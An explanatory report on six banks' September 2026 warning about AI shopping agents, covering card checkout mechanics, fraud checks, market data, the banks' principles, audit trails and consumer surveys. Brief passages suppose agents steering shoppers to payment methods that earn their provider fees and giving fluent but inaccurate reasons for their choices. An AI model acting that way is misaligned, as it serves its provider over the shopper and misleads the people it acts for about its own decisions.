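# The warning by six banks about AI shopping agents, September 2026: fraud, payment and privacy risks

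## How an AI agent shops and pays online

An AI shopping agent is an AI system that searches for and chooses goods for a user and, with the user's permission, pays for them. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which such an agent carries out some or all of the buyer's steps. OpenAI, Google, Meta and other technology companies promote these agents. On 22 September 2026, six banks from five countries published a joint report about them. The banks supported the idea but warned that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, as Reuters reported in *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Much of the warning depends on how an online card payment made by software differs from one made by a person.

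### One purchase, from request to dispute

Suppose a shopper in Britain tells an agent to buy size 8 running shoes, spend at most £150, and pay with the shopper's credit card.

The agent turns the request into search queries, reads shop pages and reviews, and finds pairs that are in stock in the right size. It then chooses one or gives the shopper a shortlist. The instruction doesn't specify the brand, the colour, whether the shoes are for road or trail, or whether the £150 includes delivery, so the agent has to decide these itself or ask.

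The agent checks out with the merchant, the shop that sells the shoes, by supplying a delivery address and a means of payment. The merchant sends the card details and the amount to its payment processor, a company such as Stripe that handles card payments for shops, and the processor passes the request to the merchant's bank. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, links that bank with the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card, and sets the rules between the two banks.

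Within a second or two, the issuer's systems check that the card is valid and has enough credit left, estimate the chance of fraud, and approve or refuse the payment. An ordinary approval request gives them the merchant's name, its line of business and the amount, say £139, but not the shoe size or the shopper's £150 limit. The issuer can therefore approve a payment without being able to tell whether the agent bought what the shopper asked for.

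The merchant then ships the shoes. The issuer pays the merchant's bank through the network, usually within days, and the shopper repays the issuer when the card statement arrives.

If the parcel never comes, or the shoes are fake, the shopper normally asks the merchant for a refund first. If that fails, the shopper can ask the issuer to dispute the payment. A chargeback is the return of a disputed card payment to the cardholder under the card network's rules. The issuer files the chargeback with a stated reason, the merchant's bank takes the money back from the merchant, and the merchant may respond with evidence such as a delivery record. The usual reasons cover a stolen card, a processing error or a failing by the merchant. None of these fits well if an agent orders size 6 by mistake and the shop ships size 6.

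### Two ways to check out

An agent can buy from an online shop by filling in the shop's ordinary web form. It controls a browser, reads the page, selects a size, types in the name, address and card number, and presses the pay button. The merchant doesn't have to prepare anything, so the agent can buy from almost any shop that does not block it. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online merchants, tracked agents' orders over the Black Friday weekend in *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which lists Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent among the agents that shop this way.

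The alternative is a connection provided by the merchant, through which the agent's provider and the merchant's order system exchange data directly. OpenAI launched one, Instant Checkout, on 29 September 2025 to let shoppers buy inside its chatbot, ChatGPT. A shopper might ask for the "best running shoes under $100", an example from OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). ChatGPT shows matching products, and the shopper taps "Buy" and confirms the delivery and payment details. According to Search Engine Land's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT brings agentic commerce to life*, ChatGPT passes these details to the merchant, receives the delivery options and relays the shopper's choice. The merchant accepts or declines the order, charges the card through its own processor, ships the goods and handles returns. The merchant's side receives a payment token instead of the card number. Such a token works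 only for a set merchant, device or agent, and OpenAI's tokens were also for a fixed amount.

OpenAI required shoppers using Instant Checkout to explicitly confirm each step of an order. The agent saved them some browsing, but they still decided whether to buy and pressed the button themselves. An agent that fills in a shop's form can also stop and ask for confirmation, but the form does not require it to.

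Instant Checkout did not last in that form. It opened with American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for craft and vintage goods, and handled one item at a time. OpenAI promised that over a million merchants on Shopify, whose software runs online shops, would follow. In early March 2026, press reports put the number of live Shopify merchants at a dozen. Shopify's own count was nearer 30, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. On 24 March, OpenAI acknowledged in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had lacked flexibility. It said merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products.

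*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (Modern Retail, 2026) reports that Etsy had not seen a large volume of sales through the feature, according to a company spokesperson. Walmart executive Daniel Danker said that products sold inside the chatbot converted visitors into buyers at about a third of the rate of products that linked to Walmart's site. Shoppers feared that five items bought one by one would arrive in five boxes. One retail executive thought the feature would not be ready without live stock levels, coupons and loyalty schemes, and Circana adviser Marshal Cohen pointed out that shops also want the chance to show customers their other products. These complaints are about convenience and who controls the relationship with the customer. Nobody in the article blames fraud, so the retreat from Instant Checkout is poor evidence either way on whether agent payments are safe.

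Checkout in the chat remained available at some retailers. The clothing chain Gap moved into it while others left, according to Axios's *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners after the announcement. That may be why Forter was still recording ChatGPT orders through a merchant connection in November.

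### Why card security expects a person

In a physical shop, the buyer presents a card with a chip, but an online merchant receives a string of digits that a thief could type just as easily. For decades, merchants had to work out whether online buyers were who they claimed to be and whether the card was theirs. In *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (2026), the payments commentator David Birch describes an industry that grew up around that problem, including 3-D Secure and chargeback handling. The industry relies on indirect evidence that the cardholder is present.

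Some of this evidence comes from the device. A merchant's fraud software records the internet address, browser type, screen size, time zone and any cookies from earlier visits, and compares them with the details recorded when the card was used before. Other evidence comes from behaviour. People scroll, hesitate, go back to check the size chart and type at an uneven pace, while a script testing stolen card numbers tends to go straight to the payment page and fill it in at once.

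3-D Secure lets a card's issuer ask the cardholder to confirm an online payment. The merchant's checkout first sends the issuer data about the device and the order. If the risk seems low, the issuer may let the payment through without asking the cardholder. Otherwise it issues a challenge, and the cardholder either approves the payment in the bank's app, often with a fingerprint, or enters a one-time code from a text message. These challenges are common in Britain and the EU, where rules require two independent proofs of identity for many online payments. US rules have no such requirement. When a payment has passed 3-D Secure, network rules generally shift the cost of fraud from the merchant to the issuer, so banks have a direct interest in whether the check still works.

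Last comes the click on "Pay". The merchant treats it as consent: a person saw the basket, the price and the terms, and agreed.

The table follows the £139 order through each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | A person buys | An agent fills in the form | An agent uses the merchant's connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and internet address | A phone or laptop the shopper has used before | Often a browser in the provider's data centre; little changes if the agent runs on the shopper's own device | The provider's servers, which the merchant can recognise |
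| Behaviour on the page | Uneven typing, scrolling, pauses | The pace and path of software | None, since nobody visits the page |
| 3-D Secure challenge | The cardholder approves the amount and the merchant | Works if the shopper is there to respond | Works if the provider passes the challenge to the shopper |
| Click on "Pay" | The shopper's own | The agent's, unless it hands control back | The shopper's own, under Instant Checkout's design |
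| Card and delivery address | Match earlier orders | Match earlier orders | A payment token may replace the card number; the address still matches |

Agents that fill in checkout forms cause the most disruption. To the merchant's software, a legitimate order can look like a script using someone else's card on an unfamiliar device. Forter warns shops that such agents "look like the automation that bot rules stop", and that blanket blocks turn away real customers. Forter sells the finer-grained screening it recommends instead, but the problem exists regardless. Shops that keep their old rules refuse good orders, but relaxing those rules for anything resembling an agent lets criminals get through by imitating one.

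3-D Secure is a stronger check, but an agent may be able to complete it for the shopper. If the shopper has gone to bed, the challenge expires and the purchase fails. To avoid that, the shopper might let the agent read text messages or email, and the agent could then find and enter the one-time code. The issuer would record a successful check, though the code proved only access to the messages. Fingerprint approval in the bank's app is harder to hand over to an agent.

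When the agent presses "Pay", the shopper has already given consent in the earlier instruction about size 8 and £150. The agent's provider holds that instruction, and the merchant and the card issuer cannot see it. Changing the settings on a fraud filter cannot make up for the loss of the shopper's own click. Card networks and technology companies want to address this with signed mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a shopper authorised an agent to buy and within what limits.

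### How far the market had come by late 2026

Published figures on "AI shopping" mix several quantities. Forter separates shoppers who click through to a shop from an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent itself placed. Orders placed by agents are by far the smallest of the three.

The British department store John Lewis said searches from AI agents had risen to 2.5% from 0.3% a year earlier, according to Reuters. *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (The News International, 2026) attributes the same figures to the outgoing managing director, Peter Ruis, but describes them as the share of customers who used tools like ChatGPT to look for products. Under either description, the share grew about eightfold but was still small, and it doesn't measure purchases.

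American data from the end of November show the same early stage on a larger scale. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday. Those visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, compared with 17% a year earlier. Adobe counts clicks on links, so these shoppers took advice from a chatbot and then went to the shop themselves.

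The best available figure for spending through AI agents comes from Stripe. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about one dollar for every 2,000 of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same period of 2025. At $218 each, the average agent order Forter saw this season, it amounts to roughly 90,000 orders. The figure excludes other processors' orders, and Stripe may not recognise every agent that types a card number into a form, but even ten times the amount would be small. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called it "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who tried it seemed to be coming back.

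Forter reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders over the long weekend as in the 2025 peak season, and 16 times as many at the end of November as at the start of September. These figures seem quite different from the other company's, but both can be right. Forter publishes multiples without order counts, and growth from a very small base can produce a large multiple.

In the week of 7 September, 15% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' own pages, and the rest used a merchant's connection. By the week of 23 November, 80% went through shops' own pages. Muse, which Meta introduced in September, placed 53% of all agent orders in that later week. The consultancy Bain had expected shoppers to move from research to paying inside a chat, where they would authenticate each payment, and only then to agents that buy for them. In this small market, paying inside a chat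 stalled while buying by agents grew, mostly through shops' own pages, the route that gives merchants and issuers the least evidence of a human buyer.

OpenAI announced personal assistant agents called "dots" on 29 September 2026, exactly a year after it launched Instant Checkout, as Bisaha (2026) noted in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent payments in Europe in July with more than 30 issuers and merchants. One of them is Frasers, the British group that owns Sports Direct.

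## What the six banks said on 22 September 2026

The six banks called their document *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The signatories, all of which issue payment cards, were NatWest of Britain, Bank of America and Capital One of the United States, ING of the Netherlands, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB Bank of New Zealand. ASB belongs to Commonwealth Bank, so the six banks represent five banking groups.

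PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) describes the warning as part of a set of principles. The banks set out the conditions under which they want shopping agents to grow, along with proposals they plan to discuss with policymakers. They did not ask anyone to stop or delay the technology, and the principles have no legal force.

NatWest said on its web page for Sibos, an annual financial industry conference, that it had been working with other global banks on principles for trusted agentic commerce. Some of the ideas are older. In an article on what would shape agent shopping in 2026, NatWest had already called for industry-wide standards and for "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on new customers. In November 2025, UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, asked regulators, government and industry to clarify how liability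 rules apply when agents act for consumers. It feared that a flaw in one agent could cause errors in connected agents, and that nobody could then trace the fault. It also wanted policymakers to consider the responsibility of technology companies when criminals use their models for fraud.

### The risks, and the evidence for each

The banks began with their customers' views. "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," they wrote, in a passage Reuters quotes. The banks said customers like the idea of shopping agents but worry that an agent will buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to a scam, and do not know whom to turn to if that happens. Surveys can test these claims about customers' opinions, and NatWest has published one of its own, but the claims are not evidence of how often agents make such mistakes.

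The most concrete risk in Reuters' account is that agents ask customers for their card details and enter them directly into websites. For example, a shopper buying running shoes might type the card number, expiry date and security code into a chat, and the agent would copy them into the shop's form. The agent's provider may then hold a copy in the chat history, as well as any the shop keeps. A thief who obtains either copy can try the card at other shops. A stolen payment token would be much less useful. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, also reported for Fox Business that agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

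Forter's order data support part of this claim. By late November, four in five agent orders on its network went through shops' ordinary pages, where an agent may well have to type in a card number. The data do not show how many agents typed one in, since some shoppers have a card saved at the shop. They also do not show that any thief exploited this.

The banks also warned that agents could steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. Suppose a shop offers the shoes for £139 by card or £135 by bank transfer. An agent told to find the lowest price would pick the transfer, even if it is working as intended. If the parcel never arrives, the shopper cannot ask for a chargeback, because chargebacks exist only under card network rules. An AI company could also steer shoppers deliberately, for instance towards a wallet it owns or a payment firm that pays it a fee. Reuters' account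 gives no case of an agent doing either, so this is a prediction based on incentives, though a plausible one.

Criminals could also impersonate or take over an agent or a merchant. An impostor might pose as the shopper's agent and order goods the shopper never wanted. Or a genuine agent might pay a fake shop for shoes that do not exist. The bank would see an approved card payment in both cases, but the shopper consented to a purchase only in the second, which affects who can get a refund.

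The document also names new forms of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away money or access. A shopper who is used to an agent asking for a code to finish an order could easily give one to a criminal who sends a similar message.

The remaining risks are unclear responsibility and more disputes for merchants. Payment executives outside the group had raised the same problem. In an example Payments Dive reported from the Money 20/20 conference in Las Vegas, a consumer asks an agent for a navy blue T-shirt, gets a red one and calls the bank. Serge Elkiner of Paze, a payment service that American banks own, asked, "who says that agent bought the right thing?" Another executive, Lozanoff, said the rules were "not fully formed yet". Even if the agent ordered red and the shop sent red, the shop could still have to pay for the return, answer a chargeback, or both.

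The claim that disputes will increase is a forecast. Agents still place too few orders to visibly change national dispute figures. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that a majority of financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as agentic commerce grows. That is evidence of what the industry expects, and Mastercard sells fraud protection.

Like the banks, which claim that technology is outrunning standards, a guest article in American Banker in June argued that the industry was working faster on letting agents pay than on checking who they were. It compared this with the early years of online shopping, when merchants began to accept cards they could not see, fraud prevention lagged behind, and the industry lost billions before it contained the problem. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because issuers now have fraud scoring, payment tokens and 3-D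 Secure, which early online shops lacked, so losses need not follow the same course. However, those tools rely on signs of a human cardholder, and many of these are missing when an agent fills in the form.

### Five principles and one pair of shoes

The banks' five principles are transparency, security, privacy and data protection, choice, and interoperability (the ability of different companies' systems to work together). The table shows one way to apply each principle to the £139 order and does not quote the banks.

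| Principle | AI company | Merchant | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tells the shop and the issuer that an agent is placing the order; tells the shopper why it chose this pair and whether anyone paid to promote it | Shows the full price and return terms in a form that the agent can read | Shows the shopper which agent made the payment |
| Security | Proves the agent's identity and avoids storing card numbers | Checks that identity before accepting the order | Issues a payment token and enforces its limits |
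| Privacy and data protection | Passes on the size, address and means of payment, but not the rest of the chat | Uses the details to fill the order, not to build a profile | Uses the purchase record to settle disputes, not to sell loans |
| Choice | Lets the shopper pay with any suitable card | Decides which agents to accept | Lets customers use agents from companies other than its partners |
| Interoperability | Uses a shared format for identity and instructions | Serves several agents through one connection | Reads the same information whichever network carries the payment |

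Three of the proposals that the banks plan to take to policymakers concern fraud, payment or privacy risks. Reuters lists them as a requirement to disclose that an AI agent is involved in a transaction, greater transparency about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data.

Disclosure is the simplest of these to write into a rule. It would help an issuer tell the shopper's agent from a criminal's script, but only if the issuer could also verify the agent's identity, since a criminal could falsely label a script as a shopper's agent. Disclosure also has a drawback for the AI company, because a shop that can recognise an agent can block it.

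Making an agent's decisions transparent is harder. An agent can give a fluent reason for choosing a pair of shoes even if something else determined the choice, for example the order in which the shop listed its products. A rule would work better if it covered facts an outsider can check, such as which shops the agent searched, what prices it found and whether its provider earns a commission.

The banks say that consumers and merchants should both be free to choose which AI-powered shopping services they use, Reuters reports. Those choices conflict when a shopper uses an agent that a shop refuses to deal with. The shop may have a good reason to refuse, such as a wave of fraudulent orders, or may simply want customers to see its own advertisements. The principle of free choice alone does not settle which reasons justify a refusal.

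### A record from instruction to outcome

According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), the banks also want each transaction to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, what authority the customer gave it, and what happened before and after payment.

For the running shoes, the instruction would be "size 8 running shoes, at most £150". The authority might be permission to make one purchase with one card before Friday. Before payment, the record would include the product page the agent read, the size it selected and any confirmation from the shopper. After payment, it would include the issuer's approval, the shop's order confirmation, the delivery and any refund.

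Such a record would help with a dispute that today's chargeback reasons handle badly. Suppose size 6 shoes arrive. If the instruction and the order both say size 8, the shop sent the wrong pair. If the instruction says size 8 and the order says size 6, the agent made the mistake. If the instruction says size 6, the shopper made the mistake. The issuer can't tell from an ordinary approval request which of these happened.

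Once the cause is clear, who must pay would depend on contracts, card network rules and the law, not on the record. Some disagreements would also remain even with an accurate record. If the shoes cost £148 and delivery adds £6, a record of "at most £150" doesn't show whether the shopper meant to include delivery.

An audit trail would have to link the AI company's record of the instruction, the shop's record of the order and delivery, and the issuer's record of the payment. It would also have to show whether anyone had altered those records. Otherwise, the AI company could be the only source of evidence about its own agent's mistake. Signed mandates are one way to record the instruction and its limits at the start.

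US legislators were already considering a bill, dated 21 July 2026, that addresses part of the problem. According to Fortune (2026), it covers agents that act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require them to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority to an agent. The banks want a record that covers the agent, the retailer and the payment service, but Fortune notes that the bill does not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across all three.

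A full audit trail would be in tension with the banks' own privacy principle. People shop for medicines, pregnancy tests and presents for people they would rather not name, and an issuer that received every instruction would learn far more about its customers than it does from card statements. Each company could keep its own part of the record and release it only when a customer disputes a payment, but the issuer would then have less information when deciding whether to approve the payment.

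### What the banks stand to lose

Card issuers earn a fee, called interchange, on each card payment. In Britain and the EU, the law caps it at 0.3% for consumer credit cards, or about 42p on the £139 shoes. The United States has no equivalent cap for credit cards, and fees of around 2% are common there, or about $2.80 on a $139 purchase. Issuers also earn interest from many customers. An issuer loses this income when an agent sends a shopper to another payment method, and the loss per sale would be greater for Bank of America and Capital One than for NatWest or ING. Capital One has a further stake because it bought the Discover card network in 2025.

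The banks therefore have a financial reason to object to steering, whatever its effect on shoppers. Their argument is strongest for an expensive order from an unfamiliar shop, where a chargeback could be worth much more than a small discount. It is weaker for a £4 coffee from a café the shopper visits every day, where a cheaper payment method may be a sensible choice as long as the shopper knows it offers less protection.

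A larger commercial threat is that customers might stop choosing a bank or card themselves. Visa's consulting arm warned financial institutions about a market "where agents, not consumers, choose the financial partner". An agent could compare cards before every purchase, or move idle money out of an account that pays little interest. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, Hawkins, a payments expert, described the risk to banks' deposits from services such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which lets agents manage customers' cash and investments. Another expert, Crone, argued that banks had to bring language models into their own services, "because the one who enrolls is the one who controls". Whoever signs up the customer and stores the card can influence what the customer uses next. Visa and the consultants who advise banks on such changes have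 services to sell, but their reasoning does not depend on that.

Banks had hoped that customers' familiarity with them would protect them. In a March 2025 Bain & Company survey, US consumers were more comfortable buying through AI tools linked to retail and payment brands they knew than through ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Bain later found consumers more willing to shop with the newcomers. Lee McNabb, NatWest's payments and digital assets lead, argued in the foreword to a NatWest report on agent payments that AI makes the role of trusted institutions "more important, not less", a view that would benefit the bank if customers and policymakers shared it.

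NatWest found similar worries among some merchants, who were concerned about losing direct contact with customers, competing only on price and paying new intermediaries. A rule that stopped AI companies from tying shoppers to one payment method or one set of shops would suit both merchants and banks.

None of this makes the warning false. Banks often have to refund customers when a thief uses their cards, so they and their customers have largely the same interest in preventing the theft of card details. Their interests differ over who should do the work of making agents safer and who should take the blame when something goes wrong. According to Reuters, the proposals for policymakers cover how agents disclose that they are agents, make decisions and handle data. Most of that work would fall to the companies that build and run the agents. Reuters mentions no promise by the banks to refund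 a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing, though the banks said uncertainty about protection was one of customers' main fears.

### Whether the banks were late

The day after publication, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) contrasted the banks' call for standards with the progress that payment companies and financial technology firms were already making. The dates support the comparison.

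In July, the Emerging Payments Association Asia and HSBC, which is not one of the six banks, launched a working group on standards and liability for agent payments in the Asia Pacific region (Bacudo, 2026, *HSBC joins Asia AI payments group on liability rules*). The Agentic Payments Alliance followed in August. American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* lists 26 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard, the payment processor Fiserv and several cryptocurrency companies, but none of the six banks.

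On 10 September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a joint framework for identifying and verifying agents. According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), the framework should let card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents while each keeps its own risk controls. A week later, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had also released products to manage the risks of agents. EMVCo, which writes the global technical specifications for card payments, also has a task force on agents. The banks published their principles on 22 September.

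Two of the signatories were already working on payments by AI agents, which partly answers the charge that the banks were behind. In February, Commonwealth Bank's *New eCommerce platform for CommBank’s business customers* (2026) promised merchants access to "Agentic Commerce acceptance", the ability to take payments from agents. In April, ASB and three other New Zealand banks joined a Visa programme that examines how such payments could work (Visa, 2026).

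ING also carried out a live purchase. A customer told an AI assistant their preferred type of concert, dates and budget. The assistant suggested tickets on the website of the Royal Concertgebouw Orchestra, the customer chose from these and approved the purchase, and the assistant completed it. ING describes the AI as carrying out every step from choosing the tickets to paying, but by ING's own account the customer chose the tickets and approved the purchase. The test therefore did not cover the hardest case in the banks' document, in which an agent decides and pays while the customer is away.

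The six banks had begun to use the technology, but others were further ahead in writing its rules. This is fairly normal for card payments, where networks write most of the technical rules and issuers apply them. The banks' principles can serve as a list of what issuers need from those rules, which may still be useful if the networks have not settled the details. The banks have less influence over payments that avoid cards. The cryptocurrency companies in the Agentic Payments Alliance could build payment methods without issuers or chargebacks.

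### What followed by December

Much of the early coverage focused on the dangers. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026), on a computer security site, presented the document as a warning about fraud, privacy and payments. The banks' support for agent shopping and their request for an audit trail got less attention in the headlines, although PYMNTS ran a separate article on the audit trail request on the day of publication.

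Over the autumn, before any new rules were in place, agent orders on Forter's network shifted towards shops' own pages, where agents may enter card details in the way the banks had singled out as risky.

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining how banks' policies assign liability when customers use AI agents, and whether those policies are unfair.

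## What consumers say about letting an agent buy

Reuters reported that the six banks described customers as keen on shopping agents but unsure whether AI would act in their interests. Surveys give some support to both claims, because people like advice from AI but mostly dislike the idea of it spending their money unsupervised. How many would allow unsupervised spending is much harder to establish, as published figures range from under 10% to almost 70%.

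### NatWest's own research

NatWest's *Agentic Payments and the Rise of Delegated Commerce* combines three rounds of research. In May and June 2025, the bank held interviews and surveyed 753 people. Between January and June 2026, it held 35 more interviews and collected 1,009 survey responses. In March and April 2026, it spent an hour with each of 25 retail consumers and 15 merchants, selected to reflect the British market.

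Across the financial tasks in the study, 66% of people preferred AI to do research and make recommendations, while 12% wanted it to decide and act for them. NatWest doesn't say which survey produced these figures, and the earlier one ended before OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, when few people had bought anything through a chatbot.

The figures cover managing money as well as shopping. For example, 55% were willing to use AI to find the savings account with the best interest rate, 50% to budget and track spending, and 48% to find investments. A bad investment can cost far more than a pair of shoes in the wrong size, which the shopper can usually return. So the 12% may understate how much freedom people would give a shopping agent.

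NatWest found that people's willingness to let an agent act depended on the decision. They needed little explanation for an alert about unusual spending. They wanted to see a transfer into savings before it happened, and to make the final decision themselves on any borrowing. They were willing to let an agent choose the payment method at checkout with minimal explanation, as long as the choice felt safe and familiar.

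That last finding is awkward for the banks, because people are relaxed about letting an agent choose how to pay, and that is the decision where the banks fear steering. A shopper who thinks the choice affects only balances and reward points may not notice that an agent has given up the chance of a chargeback.

### Where "one in ten" comes from

Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control* reports that only one in ten consumers are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. Mastercard took that figure from Gartner (2026), a research company that advises businesses. Gartner surveyed 322 US consumers in January 2026 about different kinds of goods. At most 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision, and that was for cheap items such as personal care products and household supplies, while 31% would let AI narrow the choices for household supplies.

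With 322 people, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way. Mastercard also changed the meaning slightly by describing an agent completing the purchase, whereas Gartner describes AI making a purchase decision, which need not include paying. Mastercard's own, vaguer finding is that over two thirds of consumers don't yet trust AI agents.

A much larger survey gives a similar number. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, a report by the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 25,590 people online in 16 countries in January 2026. They separated three levels of delegation:

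- 74% would have an agent carry out specific instructions, such as returning a pair of shoes.
- 32% would let it choose a product within a budget, then check the choice before approving payment.
- 9% would let it start and complete purchases by itself within set limits.

Openness to the last level was 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, and between 7% and 9% for every other type of purchase.

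The same report opens with the finding that 74% trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. This is compatible with the 9% figure, because someone can trust an agent more than a friend and still not want either to buy things unsupervised. But the 74% figure alone would give readers the wrong idea of how much freedom people want to give an agent.

### A survey from outside the payments business

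Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, does not sell payment services. In September and October 2025, the research organisation NORC surveyed 4,073 US adults for Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). NORC recruits its panel from a random sample of households and reaches some members by phone, so the survey included people who are rarely online. The margin of error is about two percentage points.

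Of those surveyed, 64% said they would be uncomfortable with an agent that buys routine products or services when it detects that they are running low, without asking for approval each time. Another 12% were unsure, and just under a quarter would be comfortable. More people, 74%, were uncomfortable with an agent that applies for a loan or credit card, and fewer were uncomfortable with one that moves money between their own accounts to avoid fees.

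When asked what would make them more comfortable with agents making financial decisions, 47% of respondents chose being able to reach a human who could stop the agent, 45% chose approving each action, and 44% chose a full refund if the agent made a mistake. A quarter said that nothing would make them more comfortable.

Consumer Reports has some ties to the industry. Its *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes prototypes it developed with help from Visa and Skyfire, a company working on payments by agents. Even so, Consumer Reports has less to gain from a particular answer than a bank or card network does, and its sample is the best of those described here.

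### How the question changes the answer

Other surveys seem to contradict these results. In August, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that the marketing agency Croud had found that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without their approving the purchase. YouGov found that 42% were likely to let AI make purchases for them. The pollster Ipsos found large differences between generations, according to Practical Ecommerce. *Britons wary of AI making shopping decisions for them* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the advertising group Dentsu found most people in Britain were uncomfortable with the idea.

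| Survey | Sample and date | What the agent would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Wright and colleagues) | 25,590 people in 16 countries, January 2026 | Start and complete purchases within set limits | 9% open to it |
| Gartner | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | Make the purchase decision | At most 11% willing |
| Consumer Reports | 4,073 US adults, autumn 2025 | Buy routine items without approval each time | 64% uncomfortable |
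| Ipsos (Practical Ecommerce) | 1,500 US adults, February 2026 | Choose and buy a product without approval | 27% of Gen Z would allow it, 4% of Gen X |
| YouGov | 1,000 Americans | Make purchases on the person's behalf | 42% very or somewhat likely to allow it |
| Croud (ConsumerAffairs) | Over 2,000 US consumers, reported August 2026 | Buy something without approval for that transaction | 69% would allow it |
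| Dentsu (Salivio) | 2,003 UK adults, reported June 2026 | Make purchases on the person's behalf | 65% uncomfortable |

The word "something" in Croud's question probably explains much of the survey's high figure, because someone who would let an agent reorder dish soap but nothing else can truthfully say yes.

EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* reports that 53% of the likely adopters who make up YouGov's 42% would want to approve even purchases under $100, so about 20% of the whole sample would let an agent make a small purchase without asking. This is close to the Consumer Reports result for routine goods. It is also close to the 24.2% who would let an agent complete purchases of £50 to £100, or the same in euros, in a survey of five European countries by the payment company Ecommpay, reported by CFOtech UK. So perhaps a fifth to a quarter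 of people would delegate a small, specific purchase, and about a tenth would give an agent general permission to shop.

Age seems to matter more than country, at least between Britain and the United States. The Dentsu and Consumer Reports figures are almost identical, despite different wording, while Ipsos found a nearly sevenfold gap between generations. There is less evidence for the other signatories' home markets. Accenture covered 16 countries, including Australia but not New Zealand or the Netherlands. Visa's research in the United States, Australia and New Zealand found that about one in three people expect to use AI shopping assistants regularly, but that includes using them to find products as well as to buy them.

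### Whether people have become more willing

Most of these surveys came before September 2026, when Meta introduced Muse. Gartner's 11% in January and Croud's 69% in August come from questions too different to show a trend.

Bain offers a better comparison because it has tracked American shoppers over time. It surveyed more than 2,000 US consumers for its 2025 study. In later research, it found that 59% were using AI to research products, up from 36% in March 2025.

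Bain also found that shoppers are increasingly willing to buy through AI newcomers. That finding concerns which companies people would use. It doesn't show that they would let an agent pay without asking, so it is consistent with low figures for autonomous buying. Bain describes most use of AI in shopping as research and comparison.

### Whose interests, and whose responsibility

Few surveys include a direct question about whether an agent would be on the shopper's side. The nearest evidence comes from Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops. TechRadar reports that the company found most people fear AI helps retailers more than it helps them, and that 66% of US shoppers would not let AI buy for them even to get a better deal. Russell reports in *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* that 75% of people surveyed by the marketing company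 Quad said they would trust agents less if brands' money influenced the recommendations. Quad's question was close to a leading one, but in Accenture's analysis, perceived impartiality also became a key requirement once people considered fully autonomous purchasing.

These results support the banks' sentence about consumers' doubts. Whether the doubts are justified depends on how agents really choose.

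There is stronger evidence that people don't know who would be responsible for a mistake. Consumer Reports asked about harm from a financial decision that an agent made without specific approval. A third would hold the financial company that provided the agent most responsible, and a quarter would choose between that company and the technology company depending on which was at fault. Only 6% would blame the technology company alone, and 6% themselves. When YouGov asked about an unwanted purchase, 36% said the consumer was responsible and 33% said the company offering the AI service was.

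Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada expected the AI platform to be held responsible for a mistaken purchase, but weren't confident that anyone would protect them. Three quarters were uncomfortable with an agent paying autonomously, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. Limits are central to the industry's plans for agents, but limits alone may not reassure people who also want to know who will refund them.

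### What merchants say

The 15 merchants in NatWest's interviews wanted agents to bring more sales, larger orders or customers they could not otherwise reach. They also wanted predictable fees and clear rules for handling disputes, errors and fraud. Some thought they might have to take part despite their doubts, but were unsure how much to invest or how to measure success. Ecommpay's interviews with 16 senior people in payments and commerce found similar uncertainty about liability and chargebacks.
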